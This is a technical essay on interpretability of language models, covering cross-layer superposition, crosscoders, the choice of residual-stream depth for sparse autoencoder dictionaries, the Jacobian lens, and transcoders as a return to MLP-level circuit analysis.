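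In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. The shared dictionary that Yun and colleagues fitted to all layers of BERT in 2021 identifies a feature across layers by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the inputs on which it is active. A dictionary with fixed directions would divide a drifting feature among several latents, which may also be why latents of the single autoencoder in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* were usually active at only one layer for any given token.

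A smaller experiment suggests a cause for the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, present only in the stream before the MLP, only in the MLP's output, or in both. For latents with similar strength in both, the directions in the stream and in the output were positively correlated on average, but weakly and with large variation. The researchers concluded that MLPs appear to relay many features without nonlinear change, but along a different direction. A feature may therefore appear in the outputs of several MLPs although only one of them computed it.

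Cross-layer superposition predicts features that grow over several layers, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that one layer might produce such a feature unambiguously and the next might amplify it. The Finnish example shows why the growth profile can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose layer 1 writes $a/2$, with no sailing mixed in, and layer 2 reads this and doubles it. The latent for Finnish has length 0.5 and then 1, as before, but a dictionary trained on layer 1's output would have found a clean latent.

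A researcher could distinguish these cases by removing the first MLP's output from the second MLP's input, while leaving it in the residual stream, and checking what the second MLP still writes.

| How a feature comes to appear at two layers | What the second MLP does | After the link between the MLPs is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | adds nothing to the feature | no change |
| Amplification | reads the feature and adds more of it | its contribution disappears |
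| Joint production | computes its own share from the earlier stream | its share remains |
| Several steps | uses what the first MLP wrote to compute something new | the new feature disappears |

Lindsey and colleagues do not report such an intervention, and they write that circuit analysis would be the ideal way to interpret gradual formation. Statistical comparisons of separate dictionaries provide some evidence but do not settle the matter. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues related the latents of autoencoders at adjacent layers. Many passed through from one layer to the next, some were approximately logical combinations of earlier ones, and some became more specialised in later layers. Passing through fits persistence or relaying, and the logical combinations fit computation in several steps, so neither pattern requires two layers to jointly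 produce one feature.

### Networks whose branches really are parallel

Some networks have truly parallel branches, so one branch cannot amplify another's output. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, divides most of its layers into branches that use filters of different sizes. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) initially trained autoencoders on a single branch in two of these layers, partly to save compute. She reasoned that each feature would probably be in the branch whose filter size suited it best, so little would be lost.

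She later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of one of these layers together and found that her intuition had been wrong. For each latent, she measured the share of its positive weight on neurons in the branch with 5×5 filters. Even the most specialised latent had only about 80% there, while others had almost none, and she thought many were probably best understood as spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most specialised, in line with earlier work. In a preliminary experiment on a later layer, a small fraction of latents were concentrated on the 5×5 branch and most were more distributed.

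The 80% figure overstates the spread somewhat, because a trained autoencoder is likely to give a latent small weights on irrelevant neurons. But these small weights cannot easily explain latents with large weights on several branches. InceptionV1's branches also have different filter sizes, which encourages them to specialise, whereas consecutive MLPs in a transformer have the same form and read the same stream. On the other hand, consecutive MLPs can divide a computation into steps, unlike parallel branches. The result makes cross-layer superposition more plausible but does not show how common it is in language models.

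The attention heads within a transformer layer are also parallel branches. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a sparse set of learned units and reports that about 25% of them spread across several of the original heads. Most units did not, which is a reason not to assume that superposition across branches affects nearly every feature.

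### Toy networks with one computation spread over two layers

Training can spread features over parallel branches, as in InceptionV1, and over successive layers, as in small residual networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes one such residual network. Its input has 100 features, only a few of them active at a time, and it must compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. It has a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. Each function takes only one step, so the task doesn't require the layers to work in sequence, but the network has half as many neurons as functions.

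To examine the result, the paper uses attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, be simple, and be few in number for any given input. Most components handled a single input feature and had large neuron contributions in both MLPs. These contributions closely matched those in the original network, so the spread across layers comes from the trained network, not from the method. The decomposition was less clean than for a network with all 50 neurons in one layer, with more components covering two input features.

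*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) repeats the test with an improved method and extends it to three MLPs, with 17 neurons each and 102 input features. The earlier method had struggled with more than two layers. The new method again finds components that each handle one input feature, with neurons spread over all the layers, and the output matrices of all three MLPs act as one large component. The results vary with the random seed, possibly because of unfavourable starting points.

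Almost by design, these networks have more layers than the computation has steps, which is the condition Lindsey and colleagues describe. They show that ordinary training can spread one computation over several layers, which the counting argument alone could not establish. They can't show how often this happens in a language model, where many features take several steps to compute and the layers also compute other things.

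They also suggest that an unfinished feature can be less confusing than the Finnish one. In both papers, the network writes its output along the same direction as the input. If the input is 0.8 and two MLPs each add 0.4, the stream holds about 1.2 along that direction after the first MLP and 1.6 after the second. A dictionary trained between the two MLPs could find the right direction, but its activations would be too small and there would be some interference from other features.

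### How much a single-MLP dictionary misses

In the Finnish example, no dictionary trained on a single MLP's outputs can capture the feature, because different inputs produce identical outputs. The strong version of the case against MLP dictionaries extends this to any dictionary trained on a single MLP and any feature that several layers write. But the example relies on layer 2 exactly cancelling the unwanted part of layer 1's output. If the layers' errors are unrelated, each layer carries a weak copy of the feature.

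Suppose 40 neurons together produce a feature, four in each of ten layers. Each neuron adds one unit along the feature's direction, plus typically about three units of interference from other features. The contributions to the feature grow in proportion to the number of neurons, but the interference, if independent, grows only with the square root of that number.

| Site | Feature | Typical interference | Ratio |
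|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one MLP | 4 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Sum of five MLP outputs in the stream | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Sum of all ten in the stream | 40 | 19 | 2.1 |

In this model, the feature is weaker than the interference in a single MLP's output, so a dictionary would often miss it. Halfway through the network, the residual stream contains a usable but noisy version of the feature, and the final stream contains a cleaner one. The stream's advantage is therefore a matter of degree. Other content in the stream along the feature's direction would reduce this advantage, but the calculation leaves it out.

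The same model applies to logical functions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes explicit constructions in which shared neurons compute many functions at once. Distributing the neurons of such an MLP over ten layers does not change the result, provided that the inputs and outputs occupy separate parts of the stream, because no layer then reads what another has written. Each output builds up over the layers, and no MLP contains the complete function. A dictionary on the stream before the last layer would also have to work with partial sums.

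Results on trained models fit the weaker claim better than the strong one. Dictionaries trained on the MLPs of Anthropic's eight-layer model found recognisable latents, some of them abstract. In the experiment on either side of an MLP, Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for words indicating uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", that appeared only in the MLP's output. Its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind, so a single layer seems to have computed the general concept from its instances. Gorton concluded that her single-branch latents were still valid and that the restriction had only left other features hidden. But a dictionary on one MLP most easily finds the features that MLP writes by itself, so its successes don't show how many others it missed.

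Lindsey and colleagues report that crosscoder latents peaking at a given layer are qualitatively similar to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder trained there, and about as interpretable. They describe this as anecdotal. If it holds more generally, a single dictionary in the middle of the residual stream loses little on features that are strongest at its own layer, and the features it might miss are those that peak later.

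A direct test of cross-layer superposition in a large language model would have to find a feature that no single layer computes and show that each layer still contributes its share when the link between the layers is cut. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues still described the crosscoder results as compatible with both joint production and later amplification. They sharply distinguish features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly, because only jointly formed features are evidence for cross-layer superposition.

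Parameter decomposition may be the most promising route to such a test, because it examines the computation itself and can, in principle, assign one mechanism to several layers. Shi and colleagues describe its largest demonstration, published in 2026, on a four-layer language model of about 67 million parameters. The method divided the roughly 28 million parameters outside the embeddings into 38,912 simple pieces. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use, and this number hardly changed when the method was given more or fewer pieces. In the same comparison, the number of latents that transcoders used grew with dictionary size. The stable count suggests that the pieces are less arbitrary than latents, but it doesn't measure how many mechanisms span several layers. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also still changes the model's output drastically.

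*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines what residual stream dictionaries fail to reconstruct, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries and a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the reconstruction errors destroyed the model's performance on the task, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the middle-to-late layers repaired the damage completely. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate versions of features that several layers are still producing. If so, a dictionary trained on the stream before those layers finish would leave half-formed features in its reconstruction error. The researchers tried to test this with a crosscoder but got stuck while training it, so the hypothesis remains untested.

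Theoretical results on superposition bound how many features a decoder can recover from a layer of a given width. Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features spread over several layers, because deriving one would first require defining the combined width of those layers.

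## Why the middle layer, and what it was expected to hold

If several layers write a feature together, a dictionary trained late in the residual stream is more likely to find the complete feature than one trained halfway through. Templeton and colleagues still chose the halfway point because they expected to find abstract features there. That expectation is about depth, so it could be wrong even if all the arguments for using the residual stream are sound.

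### What the architecture settles

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, so the vector for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in one about loans. After the last layer, only the parts of the vector that change the scores for the next token have any effect.

Attention makes this narrowing gradual. After the last attention layer, the vector at one token can influence only the prediction of the next token. Halfway through Gemma 2 2B, thirteen attention layers remain, so information at the tenth token can still affect the prediction of the five-hundredth. After the 25th block, only one attention layer remains. The later a layer is, the less training therefore pushes it to write anything unrelated to the next token.

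The argument for the middle layer has three premises:

1. Early layers mostly encode tokens and their immediate surroundings.
2. Late layers mostly prepare the prediction of the next token.
3. Abstract features are most common in between.

The architecture supports the first two premises only at the first and last layers. It does not determine how many blocks each phase takes, and the third premise does not follow from the other two. Features also persist in the residual stream, so its middle should hold both token-level and abstract features. Finding the depth with the best mixture requires measurement.

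### The evidence cited in 2024

The note on an eight-layer transformer in Anthropic's January 2024 updates is the most relevant of the three works on MLPs that Templeton and colleagues cited. It tentatively placed the most high-level latents in layers 4 to 6. The note lists 36 example latents, and counting those described as responding to a single token gives a rough picture of how latents change with depth.

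| Layer | Examples listed | Described as single-token | A typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | "I" in prose about romance |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | a colon in news headings |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | causes of death |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | progressive political messages |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | descriptions of conflicts between people |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | Swedish text |

The researchers were searching for latents relevant to safety, so the counts reflect what they looked for as much as what the model contains. The last row also shows that a latent can respond to more than one token without being abstract. Swedish, Hebrew and LaTeX are broad categories, but the one-layer model already distinguished categories of this sort.

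The model has eight layers and the list ends at 7, so the count evidently starts from zero. Layers 4 to 6 are therefore the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, and their outputs come between five-eighths and seven-eighths of the way through the network. The stream at the halfway point, after layer 3, contains nothing that those three layers write. Taken literally, this note supports a site closer to the one OpenAI later chose for GPT-4 than to the middle.

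The earlier Anthropic paper on more interpretable neurons describes a layout closer to the three premises. It examined transformers of up to 64 layers with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Early neurons often assembled tokens into meaningful units. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Late neurons did the reverse, turning words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as a step towards spelling "stragglers". Some neurons in the middle layers represented more abstract properties, such as numbers only when they counted people.

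The paper's blinded experiment, in which evaluators judged 60 neurons from each model, compared types of model, not depths. The layout comes instead from open-ended exploration, which the researchers called very preliminary.

The remaining citation is a video by Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah on the MLP neurons of a 40-layer model. Its title describes it as a preliminary investigation with rough early thoughts. Transformer Circuits Thread asks viewers of similar recordings on its *Transformer Circuit Videos* page to take them "with a big grain of salt".

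Evidence about MLPs also doesn't transfer directly to the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of many layers. Suppose abstract features come mainly from the MLPs in blocks 10 to 18 of a 26-block model. A dictionary trained on the neurons of block 13 would cover only one of those nine layers. A dictionary trained on the stream after block 13 could find features from four of them, and one trained on the stream after block 18 could find features from all nine, provided later layers hadn't overwritten the outputs of earlier ones. So if abstract computation is concentrated in the middle layers, the best place to read its results from the stream is somewhat later than the middle.

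### Embeddings from every layer

Researchers have since tested these premises more rigorously and on more models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested which layer of a language model gives the most useful summary of a text. They used each layer's output as an embedding, a vector that represents the text, and scored it on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping similar ones, and ranking search results. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

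In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

The finding that some intermediate layer scores higher than the final layer is weaker than it sounds, because chance alone could produce it. If a model had 25 equally good layers whose scores differed only by independent noise, the final layer would come first on 4% of tasks. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar scores, which reduces this effect without removing it. The location of the peak, averaged over 32 tasks and seen in different architectures, is better evidence than how often the final layer is beaten.

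Skean and colleagues also measured how varied the token vectors within a text are. They put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{\top}$, and typically use the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is 0.69 for two perpendicular token vectors of equal length, where $p = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, and zero for two identical vectors, where $p = (1,\ 0)$. In models trained to predict the next token, the entropy drops markedly in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The changes in BERT are much milder. Image models trained to predict the next piece of a picture have the same valley, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective rather than language.

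The valley might mean that tokens in the middle layers share information about the whole text, such as its subject, which would fit the expectation of abstract features. But the entropy also falls if a single token has a very long vector. If one of the two perpendicular vectors becomes ten times as long as the other, the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.06, although the vectors are still perpendicular. The valley alone therefore doesn't show that the middle layers represent more abstract content.

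Skean and colleagues tested whole embeddings, not dictionary latents. An embedding scores well if a simple method can use it to separate the relevant texts, even if the information is spread over many directions that no sparse dictionary would isolate. Their results support the second premise well, since the final layers seem to specialise in the training objective. They support the third premise only in the sense that general information about a text is easiest to use in the middle layers.

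Where the middle ends depends on the measurement. The survey *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison of embeddings across languages in multilingual models, in which the correlation between languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. Because the tokens usually differ between languages, a shared representation is a reasonable test of abstraction. The survey concludes that the first and last layers deal more with particular languages and the intermediate layers with concepts.

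### Reading the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic returned to the question of depth in July 2026, this time without a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. For layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the stream vector $h_\ell$ at one token changes the final stream vector at that token and at every later one, and averaged the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

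$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normalisation and unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counts, but at the intermediate layers the lens lists words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers it lists the next token instead. In other examples the lens identifies a bug in code, or a protein's biological function when the prompt gives only its raw sequence. The words it lists appear in neither the input nor the output, which is close to what Templeton and colleagues had hoped to find when they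 chose the middle layer.

The lens's lists also vary with depth. In about the first third of the model, they are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Coherent content then appears and lasts until the final few layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, similarly place the finding within "a band of intermediate layers". Their commentary draws on exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the work was in progress, so it is not independent evidence about depth.

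Early layers may hold abstract content even though the lens's output is noisy in the first third of the model. Suppose a direction at some early layer raises the score of a word by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens can't detect it. Such cancellation is more likely when many nonlinear layers lie between the stream and the output. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

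Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the model's features in the middle layers lie outside the set that the lens can read, so the abstract words found there don't show that most of the content is abstract. They also report that when the readable set was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. The middle layers seem to hold a small amount of abstract content that is very important for reasoning, along with much other material.

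### What the Sonnet dictionaries contained

The dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contained abstract latents. One responded both to code with security vulnerabilities and to general discussion of such vulnerabilities. Another, among the five most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", responded to the word for bridge in several languages. Other latents were much simpler, marking elements of Python syntax or a position in a list, whatever the list contained. The code latents also responded to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspected that more abstract latents would cover many programming languages, but had found only one concrete example, a latent for errors in code.

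"Scaling Monosemanticity" did not estimate the share of abstract latents, and most of its examples came from targeted searches. Its best evidence that the middle layer holds steps of reasoning comes from a prompt that requires several: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. Sonnet answered correctly, and its most likely wrong answer among capitals that are single tokens was Albany.

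To find the latents that mattered, the team used two measures. Ablation sets one latent to zero at one token, runs the remaining layers, and records how much the preference for Sacramento over Albany falls. This requires a separate run for every active latent at every token. A prompt of 15 tokens with 200 active latents each would need 3,000 runs. Attribution estimates the same quantity from a single backward pass. With $f_i$ for the latent's activation, $d_i$ for its direction and $z$ for the model's scores,

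$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Albany}}\big)$$

A latent with an activation of 10 gets an attribution of 0.1 if its direction hardly affects the two scores, with a dot product of 0.01. A latent with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 gets 0.6. A latent can therefore activate strongly without being important. On the Bryant prompt and a simpler one about emotions, attribution correlated with ablation at about 0.8, while activation correlated at only 0.12.

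The five latents with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. All the intermediate steps were present at one depth, but none of the five latents represented Sacramento, which suggests that the last step happens in the second half of the network. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

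A second prompt tested whether the latents only reflected the subject of basketball in California. It asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the expected answer began with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents, irrelevant here, had little effect. The middle layer therefore contained the concepts needed to answer this question as well as related ones.

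Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the Bryant prompt is "somewhat cherry-picked". When they replaced Albany with a different wrong answer, the method sometimes highlighted latents for trivia questions or geography in general. For some other prompts, the important latents mostly described the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The team suspected that most of the relevant computation in these cases happens before or after the middle layer. Preliminary results from dictionaries at earlier and later layers seemed to support this, though they give no figures.

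Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the depth claim hard to test, because any intermediate steps missing from the middle layer can be assumed to be in another layer. A fair test would fix a set of prompts in advance and compare how many intermediate steps the dictionaries find at each depth. The best layer might well depend on the prompt, with a simple lookup finishing early and a long chain of inferences finishing late.

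The emotional example shows the mixture at this depth. The prompt says that John wants to be alone and asks how he feels. Of the two most important latents, one was for a desire to be alone and the other was for sadness, which is already an inference about John. But two of the most active latents simply responded to words, one to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and the other to "alone". Halfway through the model, the residual stream still carried information about individual words, as expected of a running sum.

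### Three models of different sizes

The middle layers might also matter because that may be where large models differ most from small ones, and Sonnet is much larger than the models in earlier dictionary studies. Lindsey and colleagues examined this by training a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent then has 30 strengths, one for every combination of model and layer.

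To summarise these profiles, they used nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each profile as a sum of a few shared patterns with no negative weights. A latent that is strong only in the early layers of all three models would get a large weight on an "early" pattern and weights near zero on the rest. With four patterns, the result was:

| Pattern | Smallest model | Two larger models |
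|---|---|---|
| 1 | early layers | early layers |
| 2 | late layers | late layers |
| 3 | middle layers | little |
| 4 | little | middle layers |

The early and late patterns appear in all three models, which fits the premises that early layers encode tokens and late layers prepare the output, since all three models have to do both. The middle-layer patterns differ by model size, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. For a team that wanted to know whether dictionaries would work on a production model, this finding is a better reason to study the middle than any in the works the Sonnet paper cites, but Lindsey and colleagues published it five months after that paper.

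The note also describes the result as very preliminary. The factorisation shows where latents are strong but not what they represent, and the note does not examine the latents behind the split, so the analysis does not show that the new representations are more abstract. The crosscoder might also have learned separate latents for some features that the models share, which would exaggerate the difference between them. In a related comparison of Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, most latents found in only one version were not immediately interpretable. The factorisation also gave the two larger models the same pattern, so it does not show a further change with each increase in size.

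### How much one layer can cover

Even if abstract features are concentrated in the middle layers, a dictionary trained on one layer could miss many of them, depending on how far features persist from layer to layer. In the 18-layer model, a crosscoder latent usually peaks at one layer and declines on both sides. The table below shows what this profile implies if the peaks are spread evenly over the 18 layers and a dictionary finds a feature when the feature has at least half its peak strength at the dictionary's layer.

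| Layers on each side before strength falls below half | Found at layer 9 | Found at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 18 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 5 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| 8 | 17 of 18 (94%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

A dictionary trained on a middle layer has neighbouring layers on both sides, so it never does worse than one trained nearer the end, and it does much better if features persist across many layers. This argument for the middle layer doesn't depend on abstraction, but it assumes that the overlap in features declines equally in both directions. If features usually appear suddenly and then remain in the stream, a later layer would contain more of them.

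Because features persist across layers, dictionaries at neighbouring layers also repeat one another. In principle, researchers could train separate dictionaries and then group latents that activate on the same text. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, partly because training is random and two runs may divide the same features in different ways. A mismatch between the dictionaries of adjacent layers may therefore come from training rather than from a real change in the model. A single autoencoder for all layers, like the one trained on Pythia, avoids separate runs but may split a feature among several latents if the feature's direction changes between layers.

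Templeton and colleagues doubted that they had found anywhere near all the features even in the middle layer, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself. With limited compute, training a dictionary at a second depth would have left less for the first. They used all of it on one layer, which made sense for testing whether larger dictionaries find rarer concepts.

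Comparing layers also takes more work because their scaling laws may differ. In its April 2024 notes on scaling, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic expected the details of the trends to vary with the layer and the model. A rule for dividing compute between latents and training steps that works halfway through the network may therefore be wrong for a later layer. In Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small, reconstruction error in the residual stream rose with depth until the final layer, which suggests that the difference can be substantial.

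Comparing layers with dictionaries of the same size is therefore not a fair test. A dictionary of a million latents might capture most of the features at an early layer but only a small part of those at a late one. The late dictionary would probably contain mainly common features, since rare ones need more latents. Its shortage of unusual abstract concepts would then be due to its size, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the late layer holds fewer of them. A comparison of depths would need several dictionary sizes at each layer and a separate sweep to choose the number of training steps.

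### Halfway or five-sixths

OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 based on the same picture of depth, but with a different view of where the final phase begins. The available measurements do not clearly favour either team.

| Source | What the measurement located | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | most high-level latents in an eight-layer model | five-eighths to seven-eighths |
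| Skean and colleagues | best layer for embedding a text | often near half |
| *Brain-Language Model Alignment* | closest match between languages | three-quarters |
| Gurnee and colleagues | concepts that the lens can read | from one-third to the last few layers |

In a 26-block model, the band that Gurnee and colleagues describe would start around block 9 and might end around block 22 or 23. Block 13, halfway through the model, is well inside the band, while block 22, about five-sixths of the way through, is close to its edge. If this estimate is off by a few blocks, it would matter little for a dictionary at block 13, but one at block 22 could be among layers that already represent the next token. Since nobody knows exactly where the transition lies, this is a practical reason to choose the middle.

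The safety margin does not cancel the later site's advantages. More layers have written to the stream by then, so more jointly written features are complete, and two of the four measurements place the most abstract content after the midpoint. Researchers who want a broad inventory of a model's concepts may do better at two-thirds or three-quarters depth than at either published site. Those who want to see an intermediate step, such as "Lakers", before later layers use it to work out the answer need earlier layers as well.

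## What residual stream dictionaries leave out, and the return to the MLP

Dictionaries at several depths could show where "Lakers" and "Sacramento" first appear in a model, but not how the model got from one to the other. This is the main objection to Anthropic's move to the residual stream. A residual stream dictionary describes what the model represents at one depth, while much of the nonlinear computation happens in the MLPs between one depth and the next. Anthropic returned to MLPs with *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which calls sparse autoencoders suboptimal for analysing circuits because they "decompose representations rather than computations".

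### An AND between two sites

Suppose the stream before some MLP holds two features, each 0 or 1. Feature $a$ means "this word is a surname" and feature $b$ means "this text is about chess". One neuron computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 2b - 3)$$

and writes $c$ along a third direction. The expression in brackets is 1 if both features are present, −1 if only one is, and −3 if neither is. The new feature is therefore active only for a surname in a text about chess, which roughly means "this is a chess player".

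A dictionary trained before the MLP can find $a$ and $b$, and one trained after it can find $a$, $b$ and $c$. Comparing them shows that $c$ is new and appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both active, but not that the MLP used $a$ and $b$ to produce it. The MLP might have used another feature that accompanies them, such as one for tournament results.

Experiments can show how $c$ depends on $a$ in one text at a time. Removing $a$ from the stream makes $c$ disappear in a text about a chess player and changes nothing in a text about a politician. Averaging these results hides the rule that $c$ needs both $a$ and $b$. If one surname in ten occurs in a chess text, removing $a$ lowers $c$ by 0.1 on average, but the average would be the same if $a$ always contributed 0.1 by itself and $b$ played no part.

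Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted connections that hold for every input, which they call input-invariant. The MLP's own weights don't provide them, because a latent's direction usually involves very many neurons. If $d_a$ is the direction of $a$ and $e_c$ is the encoder row that reads $c$ after the MLP, the effect of a small change in $a$ is

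$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial a} = \sum_{k} \big(e_c \cdot w_{\mathrm{out},k}\big)\;\sigma'(z_k)\;\big(w_{\mathrm{in},k} \cdot d_a\big)$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons and $z_k$ is the input to neuron $k$. With a ReLU, $\sigma'(z_k)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Which neurons are active depends on everything else in the stream, so the sum changes from text to text.

### Transcoders

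A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues had said they would ideally train transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the idea in 2024, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, from another group, developed it the same year. Training takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the MLP's input $\tilde{x}$ and output $m$ at each token.
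2. Encode the input into $M$ latents, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$.
3. Decode the latents into a prediction of the output, $\hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce $\lVert m - \hat{m}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$.

An autoencoder differs only in step 3, where it predicts its own input. For the chess example, a transcoder needs one latent, with the encoder row $2d_a + 2d_b$, a bias of −3 and a decoder column along the direction of $c$. If $d_a$ and $d_b$ are perpendicular and of length one, the row's dot product with each is 2. Either feature alone then gives 2 − 3 = −1, which leaves the latent inactive, and the two together give 4 − 3 = 1, which activates it. A researcher can read this rule from the weights without running the model on any text.

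The same calculation links latents in different blocks. At a single token, latent $i$ in one transcoder contributes

$$f_i\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

to the input of latent $j$ in a later one, where $d_i$ is the decoder column of the first and $e_j$ the encoder row of the second. The activation $f_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product does not.

A transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* argues that its hidden units are sparse and interpretable, so a researcher can treat each one as a step in the computation. This is rarely possible with neurons.

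Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to interpret latents before looking at any example text. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, they computed the dot product of its encoder row with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent evidently responds to European surname endings, mostly Polish ones.

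Connections between tokens pass through attention. Both groups take the attention pattern on a given text as fixed, which makes the rest of the attention layer linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* uses this to explain a latent that is active inside square brackets. In the test string "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a latent for the opening bracket supplies about 104% of the inside-bracket latent's activation at the first "1" and 314% at the "3". Contributions can exceed 100% because others are negative, such as that of a latent for the closing bracket. A dictionary trained at a single site could show that the model tracks brackets, but not that it does so by adding and subtracting these contributions.

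The input and output of an MLP are both as wide as the residual stream, so a transcoder has as many parameters as a residual stream autoencoder with the same number of latents. Anthropic's 2024 argument about compute therefore does not apply to transcoders.

### Are the latents as good?

Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random latents from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M with 50 from an autoencoder trained on the same MLP's inputs. They judged each latent from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 16 of the interpretable autoencoder latents.

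That second result is relevant to the residual stream because, in Pythia models, the attention layer and the MLP of a block both read the stream as it enters the block. The MLP's input is therefore the residual stream itself, apart from normalisation. An autoencoder trained on that input has to represent information about the current token even if the MLP ignores it. A transcoder doesn't have to, which may explain why fewer of its latents are of this kind.

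In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) made a larger comparison and changed the design. With 32 latents active, a transcoder can only apply a linear map of rank 32 to its input, whereas the MLP it imitates applies one of much higher rank. Their skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

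The skip matrix models the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the latents model the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, the matrix has 5.3 million entries, under 1% of the parameters of a transcoder with 131,072 latents. It may be especially useful because MLPs seem to relay many features while changing only their direction, as the crosscoder experiments suggested.

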